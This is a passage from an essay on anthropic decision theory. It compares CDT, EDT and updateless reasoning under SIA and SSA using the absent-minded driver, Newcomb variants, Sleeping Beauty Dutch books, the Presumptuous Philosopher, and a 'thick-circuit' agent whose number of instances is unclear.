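An agent that already exists can instead take its current beliefs as a fixed prior and stop updating. In the comments on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, the reader who expected most self-modifying agents to stop updating argued that such an agent may expect its future self to act against its present preferences. It may still not want to commit to a specific policy now, because its future self will have more computing power and could find a better one. It can solve this by making itself updateless and removing any preferences that refer to itself. DiGiovanni replied that this justifies not updating only to the extent that the agent expects not updating to help in future. The agent would then have no reason to undo the updates it has already made, so any observer weights in its beliefs would remain.

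The agent could also try to reconstruct the probabilities that an outsider would assign, which are the ones Armstrong's theory uses. This is easy for the coin. For the size of the universe, the agent would have to separate what its telescopes show from the fact that someone exists to use them, and there may be no agreed way to do that. This is a serious problem in cosmology, but it doesn't affect the price of 1/2 in the thick-circuit case, where a fair coin alone determines the hardware.

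### Worlds that the evidence rules out

Many people object to paying Omega. Once the agent sees heads, she knows she won't receive the $10,000, and paying only makes her $100 poorer. To justify paying, she has to give weight to a world her evidence has ruled out.

Schwarz makes this objection with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the boxes are transparent. One box holds $1,000. A predictor has put $1 million in the other only if it expected the agent to take that box alone. The agent sees that both boxes are full. Schwarz thinks she should take both, because she is certain to get $1,000 more than by taking one. He accepts that nearly all people who take one box leave with $1 million and most who take both leave with $1,000, but he doesn't think this makes it rational to leave behind $1,000 that she can see.

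The main argument on the other side concerns consistency over time. According to the LessWrong entry, followers of CDT and EDT would both have agreed to pay if Omega had offered a binding agreement before the toss. They refuse only once they have seen heads. This gives them a reason to change how they will later choose, which an agent already following the best policy lacks. The entry also applies this to threats. If Alice has threatened to retaliate against any theft and Bob steals something small, retaliating only adds to her loss. Carrying out the threat can still be the best policy if Bob seldom steals from people who do so, because she will rarely have to retaliate.

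Someone can accept that a commitment would have been valuable and still deny that she is bound by one she never made. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* tries to make paying easier to accept by treating it as something like cooperation with one's past self, a consideration separate from which act is best now. This keeps the theory's recommendations and gives up the claim that Schwarz disputes, but it will not persuade someone who feels no duty to her past self.

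*Coherent Care*, a recent attempt to persuade doubters, doesn't claim that UDT is the perfect decision theory. One reader's comment on it shows that an agent with a policy can still respond to what she sees. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, she can take one box if both are full and take both if the large one is empty. The first part of the policy gets her the $1 million, and the second gets her $1,000 if the predictor mistakenly leaves the large box empty.

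Psy-Kosh's problem is a milder case, although *SUDT*, a post that spells out the mathematics of updateless reasoning, classifies it as a type of counterfactual mugging. A decider who answers "nay" gives up $210 on average in the situation she is in to gain $510 on average in a situation she knows she is not in. But she has not ruled out either result of the coin toss, and the group she wants to help is the same in both situations.

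The thick-circuit agent has to give up less, because it can't see its hardware and so its evidence excludes neither heads nor tails. If it could see the wires, the best policy would be to buy at any price below £1 when they were thick and refuse when they were thin. It would do the same if it updated on what it saw. A person who would never pay Omega can therefore accept the price of £0.50.

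## Why the best policy looks as if instances had been weighted

The thick-circuit agent can find its best policy without knowing how many instances it has. If an agent has already adopted the best policy and checks it with CDT from inside the situation, the check comes out right when the agent weights worlds by the number of its instances, as SIA requires, but can come out wrong when it uses SSA. Game theorists have explained where these weights come from, and their explanation shows that the choice doesn't need a true count, even though the weighting seems to suggest that it does.

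### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, imagine a man in a bar who is planning his drive home. The second exit on the highway leads home, which is worth 4 to him. The first leads to a dangerous area, worth 0. If he drives past both, he spends the night in a motel, worth 1. The two intersections look the same, and at the second he won't remember having passed the first. Each arrival at an intersection is an instance of the same decision, and the number of instances depends on what he does. There is one if he takes the first exit and two if he doesn't.

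If he plans always to exit, he gets 0, and if he plans always to continue, he gets 1. He can do better by randomising. If he continues with probability *p* at each intersection, his plan is worth

*V*(*p*) = 4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*².

This is highest at *p* = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Tossing a fair coin at each intersection is worth 5/4.

A single decision-maker can seldom gain by randomising. Following earlier work by John Isbell, Piccione and Rubinstein prove that randomising can be strictly best only if the agent may face the same decision twice in one course of events without being able to tell. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) give a practical example in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*. A program recommends content on many phones that can't communicate during the day. If it shows every user the same content, its owners learn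 little.

Suppose engineers cut the wires, each half draws its own random number, and the arm buys when either half signals "buy". The thick-circuit agent can then also gain by randomising. If the coupon costs 60p and the agent buys with probability 1/4, the arm buys 25% of the time after heads and about 44% of the time after tails. The agent gains 1.25p on average, whereas always buying would lose 10p. The price of 1/2 for the cut circuit therefore depends on the halves sharing one random number, as the two sides of an uncut wire do.

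Now suppose the driver's policy is to continue with probability 2/3, and he comes to an intersection. In three trips, he reaches the first intersection three times and the second twice on average, so under SIA his credence that this is the first is 3/5.

| | At the first intersection (credence 3/5) | At the second (credence 2/5) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit now | 0 | 4 | 8/5 |
| Continue now | 2 | 1 | 8/5 |

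Continuing at the first intersection is worth 2 because at the second he will continue with probability 2/3 and exit with probability 1/3. The two acts have the same expected value, so he has no reason to change his policy. This expected value is higher than the 4/3 he expected in the bar because SIA gives more weight to the longer trips, which pay better.

This check fails under SSA. The driver would give each possible trip its ordinary probability and divide the probability of the longer trips evenly between the two intersections, so his credence in being at the first would be 2/3. Continuing would be worth 5/3 and exiting 4/3, so a follower of CDT would abandon the best policy and always continue.

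The check also holds the driver's other choice fixed. Piccione and Rubinstein consider a driver who instead assumes that he will use the probability he adopts now at the next intersection as well. With a credence of 3/5 in being at the first, he would want to continue with probability 1/3, and would expect a payoff of 9/5 from doing so. The only policy he would never want to revise is continuing with probability 4/9, which is worth about 1.19 when he evaluates it in the bar. He combines SIA with a linked choice, which is a version of the double count in the coupon bet. Piccione and Rubinstein find both assumptions about the other choice intuitive, but think neither is right in every case.

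### Small changes to a policy

The equality at 8/5 is not a coincidence. For any policy *p*, a driver who uses CDT and SIA calculates that continuing is better than exiting by

(4 − 6*p*)/(1 + *p*).

The numerator is the slope of *V*, the rate at which the plan's value rises with *p*. The denominator is the average number of intersections he reaches on a trip. At the best policy the slope is zero, so the driver is indifferent.

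The same relation holds much more generally. Suppose an agent makes an act *a* slightly more likely by replacing whatever its policy would have chosen with *a* at each decision, with a small probability ε. Usually no replacement happens. The chance of exactly one is roughly proportional to ε, while the chance of two or more is proportional to ε² and becomes negligible as ε shrinks. To a close approximation, the plan's expected utility therefore changes by ε times a sum over all the places where the agent might decide. For each place, the term in the sum is

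(expected number of visits) × (gain from doing *a* there once, with every other choice unchanged).

CDT evaluates the second factor. Dividing the expected numbers of visits by their total gives the SIA credences. The slope is therefore the total expected number of visits times the advantage of *a* according to CDT and SIA. If the policy is the best one, no small change can improve it, so no act can look better than following the policy to an agent using CDT and SIA. An agent with several kinds of observation can apply the argument to each kind separately.

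Piccione and Rubinstein proved that every best policy passes this test, which they called the modified multiself approach because the driver treats his other self's behaviour as fixed. Jessica Taylor proved a similar result for updateless agents in 2016, the starting point for the forum post *CDT=EDT=UDT*. Tewolde and colleagues, building on work by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, show that a policy passes exactly when no small change to it brings a gain proportional to the change's size. In *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (2018), Lambert, Marple and Shoham extend the approach to games with several players and prove that such games always have an equilibrium of this kind.

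The result also helps when the best policy is hard to compute. Tewolde and colleagues show that finding the best policy is NP-hard, so probably no efficient method works for every problem. An agent can still look for a policy that passes the test by repeatedly making small changes that increase *V*.

This explains why thirders who follow CDT often choose well, but it gives little support to SIA as a theory of belief. The expected number of visits appears because a policy takes effect wherever the agent decides. Someone who had never considered which intersection she was at could calculate the same slope directly from *V*.

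### An instance that changes nothing

Suppose an agent has an idle instance, one whose act has no effect on anything the agent cares about. Under SIA, the agent must give some credence to being that instance, so its other credences fall. In the sum over places, the idle instance adds zero to the difference between any two acts. If the agent expects *k* idle instances and *N* others on average, including the idle ones multiplies every difference between acts by *N*/(*N* + *k*). This makes the differences smaller without changing their signs.

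The thick circuit can have an idle half. Suppose engineers cut the wires and connect only the upper half to the arm. The lower half runs the same program with the same inputs, but its output goes nowhere. An agent that follows SIA now gives a credence of 1/3 each to being the thin circuit after heads, the upper half after tails and the lower half after tails, so its credence in tails is 2/3. According to CDT, the advantage of buying at price *x* is

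1/3 × (−*x*) + 1/3 × (1 − *x*) + 1/3 × 0 = (1 − 2*x*)/3.

Without the lower half, it is (1 − 2*x*)/2. Both are positive when *x* is below 1/2, so the highest price stays at 1/2.

The next table shows what happens when the agent uses different counts for the instances after tails, treating any beyond the first as idle.

| Instances counted after tails | Credence in tails | Calculated advantage of buying at 40p | Highest price |
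|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 10.0p | 50p |
| 1.78 | 0.64 | 7.2p | 50p |
| 2 | 0.67 | 6.7p | 50p |
| 10 | 0.91 | 1.8p | 50p |

If no count is correct, the agent has no definite credence in tails, but it can skip dividing by the total number of instances. The sum is then −*x* + (1 − *x*), which has the same sign for every count in the table.

An agent that pays up to 2/3 for the single coupon after counting two instances makes a different mistake. It multiplies the whole gain of 1 − *x* by its credence in tails, as if each side of the wire bought its own coupon. It could instead assign the whole effect to one side, or half to each. Either way, the effects after tails would add up to 1 − *x*, and the agent would pay at most 1/2.

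The lottery in which an agent makes 1,000 copies of itself if its ticket wins works the same way. Under SIA, the agent believes that if it has won, it is almost certainly a copy whose decision gives the charity nothing. Without the copies, the calculated disadvantage of buying is $9, the difference between a certain $10 and an average of $1. The copies reduce it to about 82 cents, but a follower of CDT still refuses to buy.

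### Predictors and partial copies

So far, each instance has been a physical running of the agent. Cooper and colleagues ask whether the same test can work for something that merely depends on the agent's policy, such as a prediction. In the original version of Newcomb's problem, the box that may hold $1 million is opaque, so the agent can't see whether the predictor has filled it.

Suppose the predictor makes its prediction by running one simulation of the agent. An agent that can't tell whether it is the simulation gives each possibility a credence of 1/2. If it is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to fill it with $1 million. If it is the real agent, taking one box costs it $1,000. Provided the simulation also wants the real agent to be rich, the advantage of taking one box is

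1/2 × $1,000,000 − 1/2 × $1,000 = $499,500,

so even a follower of CDT takes one box.

The predictor might also run a second simulation and ignore it. The agent's credence in being the real one would fall to 1/3 and the advantage of taking one box to $333,000, but the agent would still take one box. Cooper and colleagues point out that anyone who can represent a dependence with *N* simulations can also represent it with *N* + 1, by ignoring one. They prove that all such representations give the same policies under CDT and SIA, and that the best policy is always among them.

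An exact representation of this kind is possible only if the thing's probability of each act is a polynomial in the agent's own probabilities, with no negative coefficients. If the dependence involves a square root, for example, a finite number of simulations can only approximate it, though they can approximate any dependence without sudden jumps as closely as one likes. In one of their examples, the agent's credence in being herself approaches zero as the number of simulations grows, yet the only policy that passes is still the best one.

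To avoid simulations altogether, Cooper and colleagues propose "generalised generalised thirding", named after generalised thirding, the usual term for SIA in game theory. Their rule weights each thing by how sensitive its behaviour is to the agent's policy. When the agent's policy moves slightly towards some act, the other thing's policy moves towards a target that can depend on the act, and the weight is the rate of that movement. For an exact copy, the target is the act itself and the weight can be 1, while something unaffected by the policy can have a weight of 0. The agent's credence in being a given thing is proportional to the thing's weight times its expected number of decisions.

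In the thick-circuit case with a second program, for example, that program has its own arm after tails and follows the agent's decision half the time. If the second program has a weight of 1/2, the agent's credence in tails is 1.5/2.5, or 3/5, and the agent pays up to 60p, the same price that policy selection gave.

The agent could also give the second program a weight of 1, with a target that follows the agent's act only half the time. Its credence in tails would then be 2/3. But if it is the second program, deciding to buy adds only half a coupon on average, so the advantage of buying is

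1/3 × (−*x*) + 1/3 × (1 − *x*) + 1/3 × 1/2 × (1 − *x*),

which is positive below the same price of 60p. Cooper and colleagues note that every problem allows infinitely many choices of weights. One could put the weight at 1/2, 1 or 20 here without disagreeing about the program or about what to pay.

Their own example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between Dorothea and her twin Theodora. Theodora wakes twice with no memory of the other awakening, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both twins cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects and 0 if only she cooperates. As in the earlier case of the drugged prisoner, if Dorothea's policy is to cooperate with probability *p*, she actually cooperates with probability 0.8*p* + 0.1. Theodora has the same probability of cooperating on both awakenings, so her probability of cooperating on each one is the square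 root of 0.8*p* + 0.1. Dorothea's expected payoff is 2.1 + 0.8*p*, so her best policy is to cooperate for certain.

Cooper and colleagues give Dorothea a weight of 0.8 and each of Theodora's two awakenings a weight of 2. Dorothea then has a credence of 0.8/4.8, or 1/6, that she is Dorothea, in which case cooperating loses her 2. If she is instead one of Theodora's awakenings, cooperating raises the chance that both awakenings cooperate by 0.2, which is worth 0.6 to her. She therefore expects cooperating to be better by 5/6 × 0.6 − 1/6 × 2 = 1/6, so the best policy passes.

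These credences are hard to accept as beliefs about who one is. Dorothea knows that she isn't Theodora, and she couldn't learn from any observation whether the weight of 2 was correct. DiGiovanni, who argued that credences should not depend on how one chooses, would have reason to reject them. Cooper and colleagues do require the credences to be independent of the agent's values. But because different weights lead to the same policies, we can't infer from successful decisions that any particular weight is right.

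### How the number cancels under evidential decision theory

EDT passes the test by another route. It needs SSA with the smallest possible reference class, which contains only the instances that have the agent's present observations. Suppose a course of events has probability *P* under some policy and contains *k* such instances. The agent divides *P* by *k* to find the weight of being any one of them. It also assumes that all *k* instances follow the policy it is evaluating, so from each of these positions it expects the full utility *U* of that course of events. Adding up the positions gives

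*k* × (*P*/*k*) × *U* = *P* × *U*.

The number *k* no longer appears. To turn the weights into credences, the agent also divides by the probability of having this observation at least once. That probability doesn't depend on how the agent responds to the observation, so it doesn't affect the choice.

The driver can use this method at an intersection. If his policy is to continue with probability 2/3, he exits at the first intersection with probability 1/3, gets home with probability 2/9 and reaches the motel with probability 4/9. The last two trips each contain two intersections, so he splits each trip's probability equally between its intersections and then counts both halves. His expected value is 2/9 × 4 + 4/9 × 1 = 4/3, the same as in the bar. The two values match for every other policy too, so he always chooses the best one. Oesterheld explains this calculation in the comments on *CDT=EDT=UDT*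 and credits the result to earlier papers by Briggs and Schwarz.

In the thick-circuit case, an agent that counts *k* instances after tails divides 1/2 by *k* and then adds up the *k* equal shares. The result is 1/2 whether *k* is 1, 1.78 or 2. If no number is correct, the agent can skip both steps without changing the result. This is also why a halfer can answer Hitchcock's Dutch book by adopting EDT, as *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* recommends. The drawback of this reference class, as the calculator bet showed, is that it makes evidence nearly useless in a very large universe.

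### Policies that pass without being best

A bad policy can pass the test with CDT and SIA. In a comment on *CDT=EDT=UDT*, Wei Dai changes the driver's payoffs to 1 for the first exit, 0 for the second and 2 for driving past both. The driver should obviously always continue and get 2. But if his policy is always to exit, he is certain that he is at the first intersection, where exiting gives him 1. If he continued just this once, he would take the second exit and get 0, so he sees no reason to change. Dai considers this result crazy.

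The value of continuing with probability *p* is now 1 − *p* + 2*p*². A small increase in *p* from 0 makes the plan worse, but a large enough increase makes it better. The policy *p* = 1/4 also passes, because the slope there is zero and the driver values both acts at 0.8. Yet it is the worst policy available, worth only 7/8 when evaluated in the bar. Dorothea has the same problem in another version of her case, where Theodora imitates her less closely. Cooperating with probability of about 0.36 then passes, although no policy is worse.

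A driver who used EDT with the smallest reference class would choose correctly here, because he would compare whole policies for this kind of intersection. *CDT=EDT=UDT* at first treated the two pairings as equivalent to UDT's original version, but its author corrected this after Dai's comments. Dai ranks UDT's original version first, EDT with SSA second and CDT with SIA last, by how well each coordinates an agent's choices.

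When the agent faces two kinds of decision, EDT with SSA can also settle on a policy that isn't the best one. In a game from Tewolde and colleagues, the agent chooses Left, Centre or Right at the first kind and X or Y at the second. Choosing Left leads to another choice of the first kind, which the agent can't distinguish from the previous one. The agent gets 5 for the sequence Left, Right, X, and 1 for the sequence Right, Y, and nothing for any other sequence.

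The best policy is to choose Left or Right with equal probability and then X, which is worth 5/4. Choosing Centre and X is worth nothing, but it passes the test with CDT and SIA because no single change leads to a payoff. It fails under EDT, where both choices of the first kind change together. But choosing Right and Y, which is worth 1, passes under EDT too. To get from that policy to the best one, the agent has to change its response to both kinds of decision at once.

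*A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) argues that even thirders who follow CDT are open to a sure loss in a generalised Sleeping Beauty case. It attributes this to CDT letting an agent's decision depend on the values of outcomes she knows to be impossible. Dai's driver decides in this way. He is certain that he will never reach the second intersection, but the payoff of 0 there stops him from continuing. The theorem about best policies doesn't protect him, because it guarantees only that the best policy passes, and he may have settled on another.

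The best policy can also fail the test if something in the environment changes abruptly with the agent's policy. Suppose a predictor pays $1 million only if the agent's probability of choosing Right is exactly 1/2, and choosing Right earns an extra $1. The best policy is to randomise evenly. But any change from that policy loses the whole $1 million, so the payment has no defined slope there to use as a weight.

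Cooper and colleagues prove that no set of credences that meets two reasonable conditions can work in all such cases. An agent must give some credence to being any exact copy of itself that has a chance of existing, and must believe that its act makes the same act by the copy more likely. It must also give no credence to being in a situation that has no chance of occurring. They construct a problem in which the only best policy fails for every such set of credences. An agent can still find the best policy by comparing the policies directly.

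Their positive results also assume that, once the policy is fixed, different decisions use independent random numbers. The two sides of an uncut thick wire use the same random numbers, so for this purpose the agent should treat the two sides as one place where its policy takes effect.

### Links between different observations

The cancellation under EDT assumes that an agent's choice is linked only to the choices of instances with the same observations. Conitzer constructed his 2015 Dutch book to show what happens when the links extend further. In it, Beauty always wakes on both Monday and Tuesday. One fair coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black, and a second fair coin determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's.

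Suppose she wakes in a white room. Three equally probable courses of events include a white room, and each includes exactly one. Her credence in each should therefore be 1/3, whether she is a halfer or a thirder. Two of the three also include a black room, so her credence that the second coin landed "opposite" is 2/3. The same holds if she wakes in a black room.

Before the experiment, a bookmaker sells her a bet for 20 that pays 42 if the second coin lands "grey". At each awakening in a white or black room, but never in a grey one, he offers her another bet for 24 that pays 33 if the second coin landed "opposite".

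| | Second coin lands "grey" | Second coin lands "opposite" |
|---|---|---|
| First bet | wins 22 | loses 20 |
| Bets at the awakenings | loses 24 once | wins 9 twice |
| Total | loses 2 | loses 2 |

The first bet is worth 1 on average, so Beauty accepts it under either decision theory. In a white room, a follower of CDT refuses the second bet because it costs 24 and she expects it to pay only 2/3 × 33 = 22. A follower of EDT assumes that if she accepts in a white room, she also accepts in a black one. Her expected gain is therefore 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4, and she accepts. She accepts in a black room for the same reason, so she is certain to lose 2.

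Her calculation leaves out one of the four courses of events. When she is in a white room, she knows that the rooms weren't black and then grey, which is the only case in which accepting in a black room loses money. She therefore counts only the black rooms where her policy wins. Judged in advance, accepting in both kinds of room loses 3 on average and accepting only in white rooms loses 1.5, so under policy selection she refuses the second bet.

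Briggs proved that halfers who follow EDT are safe from Dutch books, but Conitzer points out that her proof assumes Beauty always has the same information when she wakes. If her information can vary, the number of instances with her exact observations, which she divides by, need not match the number of linked choices, which she multiplies by. When she wakes in a white room, she divides by one, because each possible course of events contains only one white room, but she still includes the choice in the black room when she multiplies.

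A follower of EDT who treats the two colours of room as unrelated would avoid the loss, but Conitzer replies that the example can include any details needed to make the link reasonable. For instance, a brain scan might have shown Beauty that the colour of a room doesn't influence how she makes decisions. He also thinks the link is reasonable by default. If we see someone treat a person on her left kindly, we should expect her to be kind to people on her right too, unless we know of a relevant difference.

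The problem also arises without memory loss. Conitzer describes a version with two women who reason alike, one of whom wakes only in white rooms and the other only in black. They bet from a joint account that both want to maximise, and they lose 2 in every case. He is more cautious about calling the pair irrational, since several rational agents can reach a result that is bad for all of them. But these two share a goal, unlike the agents in the usual examples, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma.

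## When the welfare of each instance matters

The two women who bet from a joint account care only about how much money it holds. An agent may instead care about what happens to each of its instances. The number of instances is then part of what the agent values, and it no longer cancels out when the agent chooses a policy.

### The price as a function of the count

Suppose the thick-circuit agent is conscious and the coupon trades in pleasure instead of money. The arm still buys a single coupon. If it buys, everyone who runs on the wires gives up *x* units of pleasure, and everyone gains one unit if the coin landed tails. After heads, one instance loses *x*. After tails, there are *m* instances, and each gains 1 − *x*. An agent that values the total pleasure of its instances expects

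1/2 × (−*x*) + 1/2 × *m*(1 − *x*)

from buying, which is positive when *x* is below *m*/(1 + *m*). This gives the total utilitarian's earlier prices of 0.50 for one instance and 0.67 for two, and about 0.64 for 1.78. If the count is unsettled between one and two, so is the price, anywhere from 0.50 to 0.67.

The same formula gave a money-maximiser's price for *m* arms. An engineer can count arms but can't tell from any wiring diagram how many individuals feel the result.

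The doubt is larger if the instances feel only part of the bet. Suppose the owner pays for the coupon, and the agent minds that cost as much as losing *x* units of pleasure. The cost then arises once, however many instances there are, while *m* instances enjoy the prize. The highest price is *m*/2, so the disputed range runs from 0.50 to 1.

An agent that values the average pleasure of its instances has a highest price of 0.50 for every *m*, but only if it cares about nobody else. If it also includes one outsider in the average, its highest price depends on *m*. The average falls by *x*/2 after heads and rises by *m*(1 − *x*)/(*m* + 1) after tails, so the highest price is 2*m*/(3*m* + 1), which is 1/2 when *m* is 1 and 4/7 when *m* is 2.

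| Instances after tails (*m*) | Total | Average over instances | Average with one outsider | Average with 100 outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.90 |

An average utilitarian who cares about an ordinary range of other people, such as a hundred outsiders, needs a value for *m* almost as much as a total utilitarian does.

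### Choosing at a disputed price

Suppose the coupon costs 0.60 and the agent values the total. Buying is then worth 0.2*m* − 0.3 on average, where *m* is the number of instances in the thick wires. The agent loses 0.1 on average if *m* is 1, gains 0.1 if *m* is 2, and breaks even if *m* is 1.5.

If the count has an exact value that the agent doesn't know, the agent faces ordinary uncertainty. The value of buying rises linearly with *m*, so the agent can use the expected value of *m*. An agent that thinks one and two equally likely should use 1.5 and pay up to 0.60, rather than average the two prices to get 0.58. But if no count is correct, those probabilities don't refer to anything, and the agent needs another way to decide.

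The agent could act only where every admissible value of *m* leads to the same choice. It would then buy the tails coupon below 0.50 and refuse it above 0.67. Between those prices this rule doesn't settle the choice, and any default the agent adopts can be costly. Suppose it refuses whenever the values of *m* disagree. It is offered the tails coupon at 0.60 and later a heads coupon, which gives each instance one unit if the coin landed heads, at 0.35. The heads coupon is worth buying if *m* is 1 but not if *m* is 2, so the agent refuses both coupons. Together they cost 0.95 and pay 1 however the coin lands, so buying both would have gained every instance 0.05, whatever the number of instances.

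The opposite default, buying whenever some value of *m* favours it, is worse. The agent would pay 0.66 for the tails coupon and 0.49 for the heads coupon, and every instance would lose 0.15 for certain. If the agent could foresee both offers, it would avoid these results by choosing one policy for the pair, but it may not be able to foresee them.

It is safer for the agent to adopt a weight *w* for the thick circuit and use it everywhere. The agent then pays up to *w*/(1 + *w*) for the tails coupon and up to 1/(1 + *w*) for the heads coupon. These prices always add up to 1, so the agent never misses a sure gain or accepts a sure loss on the pair. But there is no reason to choose 1.5 over 1.4. Two agents could agree about every physical fact, adopt different weights and have no way to correct each other. The weight also binds the agent's choices outside the bet. At 1.5, the agent must spare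 the thick circuit an hour of pain before one ordinary person, but must spare two ordinary people before the thick circuit.

The agent could also hedge by buying part of a coupon, or by buying a whole one with some probability. If *m* may be anything from 1 to 2, buying the fraction (2 − 3*x*)/(1 − *x*) minimizes the largest possible shortfall from the best choice. At a price of 0.60, this means half a coupon. The agent then loses 0.05 on average if *m* is 1, when it would have done best to refuse, and gains 0.05 if *m* is 2, when it would have done best to buy the whole coupon. Its shortfall is 0.05 in both cases, so hedging avoids the risk of a larger shortfall but makes a small one certain. The right fraction also depends on where the disputed range ends, which may be as unclear as the count. An agent that admits values of *m* up to 10 should buy about 94% of the coupon at the same price.

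A fixed weight seems the best of these, since only it keeps the agent's separate choices consistent without requiring foresight. Where the weight should come from remains an open question.

### The Presumptuous Philosopher

When there are only one or two instances, a mistake about *m* does little harm. Bostrom devised the Presumptuous Philosopher, which involves far larger numbers, as an objection to SIA. In Armstrong's version, the universe contains either a trillion observers or a trillion trillion trillion, and physics gives no reason to prefer either. Physicists are about to settle the question with an experiment when a philosopher tells them the experiment is unnecessary. By SIA, he is almost certainly in the larger universe, and he will bet on it at odds of a trillion trillion to one, even against strong experimental evidence.

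These odds depend on how many presumptuous philosophers each universe contains, not on the total number of observers. If each universe contained exactly one, he would be a trillion trillion times as likely to exist in the larger universe, but any given observer there would be a trillion trillion times less likely to be him. The two effects cancel, so he would have even odds. Armstrong therefore supposes that the smaller universe contains one presumptuous philosopher and the larger universe contains a trillion trillion.

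A philosopher who follows anthropic decision theory gives each universe a probability of 1/2. The price he will pay for a coupon on the larger universe depends on what he values. If he wants the greatest total benefit for everyone, *m* is a trillion trillion and *m*/(1 + *m*) is almost exactly 1, so he bets at the odds that made him look absurd. But he no longer claims to know how large the universe is. He accepts those odds because, if it is large, a trillion trillion philosophers will each collect on the same bet. Armstrong considers this no stranger than the usual results of maximising expected utility when a huge benefit has a small probability.

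That comparison may not reassure anyone, because many people find such gambles hard to accept too. Even if an experiment favoured the smaller universe by a billion to one, the altruistic philosopher would still be willing to bet on the larger one at odds of a million billion to one. His colleagues could fairly complain that he ignores the evidence when he acts, even if he believes what it shows.

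An average utilitarian, by contrast, bets at even odds, whether he averages over philosophers or over everybody. There is one philosopher per trillion observers in both universes, so winning the bet raises the average by the same amount in either one. Outsiders raised the price of the coupon in the earlier table because their number stayed the same when *m* grew, but here their number grows in proportion.

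Armstrong also derives even odds for a philosopher who cares only about himself, though that depends on what he counts as himself. If some philosophers are selfish and others altruistic, the altruist can't count the selfish ones' winnings as a result of his own decision. They want different things and would decide differently even if they all believed their decisions were linked, so believing in the link would not make it real.

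### Dai's conversion of beliefs into values

Wei Dai attached practical consequences to the philosopher's advice. In his version, the larger universe has a trillion times as many people facing the decision as the smaller one. The experiment costs a dollar. Without it, the physicists will assume the theory of the larger universe is true and build a power plant based on it. If the theory is false, the plant will explode and kill someone.

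An updateless agent keeps the prior probability of 1/2 for each theory, but its procedure runs about a trillion times as often if the universe is large. A policy of skipping the experiment therefore saves a trillion people a dollar each in the large universe for every person it kills in the small one. An agent that adds up these gains and losses will skip the experiment unless it values a life at more than about a trillion dollars.

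The decision now depends on whether a trillion trivial benefits can outweigh a death, not on evidence about the size of the universe. Dai compared this question to Eliezer Yudkowsky's puzzle about whether it is worse to torture one person or to put a speck of dust in the eye of each of an unimaginably large number of people. Dai concluded that UDT in general turns problems of anthropic reasoning into problems of ethics.

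If he is right, opinions in one subject have consequences in the other. Someone who is confident of SIA and maximises expected utility must accept a 50% risk of killing a person to save a dollar. Anyone sure that this would be wrong therefore has a reason to doubt either SIA or their way of adding up benefits. Critics worry that mistakes will spread in the same way, so that a bad intuition about torture distorts someone's view of cosmology.

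The example is clearer without the death. Suppose an agent must choose now between one speck of dust in each person's eye if the universe is large and a hundred specks in each person's eye if it is small. An agent that adds up the specks favours the hundred by ten billion to one, and an agent that averages them across people favours the single speck by a hundred to one. The two agents agree about the probabilities and how bad a speck is, so they differ only in how they combine the welfare of many people.

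The thick circuit raises a prior question. Total and average utilitarians can both say how many people live in a given universe, but with the thick circuit, even someone who has already decided to add up welfare doesn't know what to add.

### Whether repeated splitting would reveal the weight

One objection to Dai's conclusion is that it moves the problem without solving it. Suppose someone undergoes a long series of experiments in which machines divide her into several observers. She will surely see some results more often than others, as she does when she tosses a coin many times. Those frequencies might depend on the thickness of her computer's components, or only on the program, but it seems that one answer must be true. If so, how much each instance counts is a matter of fact, and calling it a value only obscures that we don't know the answer.

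The objection is strongest when engineers actually divide the machine. Suppose they cut the wires after every tails, and both halves go on to toss their own coins. Each tails doubles the number of machines that remember it, so after many rounds a typical machine remembers about two tails for each heads. This frequency is definite, but in this case the number of machines is definite too.

Now suppose that they never cut anything. The same agent runs on thin wires after each heads and on thick wires after each tails, and learns the result at the end of each round. It remembers a single sequence of tosses, about half of them tails, and both sides of a thick wire carry that same record. Its memory would be the same whether thick wires held one instance, two or 1.78, so it could not learn which weight to use from any number of repetitions.

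Remembered frequencies can also mislead an agent when the count is clear. Dai described a case in which experimenters begin each round with a man labelled A and make two copies of him, B and C. Before learning their labels, all three guess whether they are A. The experimenters then make a new duplicate of each one who guessed correctly and give the duplicate a piece of cake. They delete everyone except A, who begins the next round. A remembers being A in every round. Yet all three should guess "not A", because two duplicates then get cake in each round instead of one.

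The objector can reasonably reply that deleting people distorts the record. If a lottery killed everyone who saw heads, the survivors would remember only tails, even if the coin was fair. The objector would therefore count everyone who ever learned a label, a third of whom were A. But calculating that frequency requires a count of observers. For the thick circuit, the objector would already have to know *m*, which they were supposed to infer from the frequency.

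She might still insist that there is a further fact about what she herself should expect to experience, beyond what every instance will remember. Someone who treats the weight as a value doesn't have to deny this. A person can care more about her children than about strangers without first discovering a fact that makes them count for more, and an agent can likewise decide how much the thick circuit matters to it. The comparison is harder to accept if the program is in pain, because the agent doesn't seem to get to decide whether one individual or two are suffering.

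### Three rules for setting the weight

An agent can avoid choosing *w* arbitrarily by taking it from a general rule. It could count every physical instance, count each distinct computation once, or weight each experience by how easy it is to describe. The table gives the highest price for the pleasure coupon when the agent adds up welfare using each rule. Two of the rules have two versions. In the last column, the engineers have cut the thick wires into two separate circuits.

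| Rule | Thick wires left whole | Thick wires cut in two |
|---|---|---|
| Every physical instance, by Bostrom's criterion | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Every physical instance, counting each complete set of working parts | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Each distinct computation once | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ease of description, finding places by their coordinates | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Ease of description, following the computer through time | 0.50 | 0.50 |

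#### Every physical instance

Counting physical instances fits the ordinary view that it is worse for two people to be in pain than one. But it requires a criterion for when there are two instances, and that criterion then matters morally. Under Bostrom's criterion, dividing a program's wires with a sheet of insulation doubles the welfare in the room if the program is contented and does serious harm if it is in pain, though the program can't notice the change in either case.

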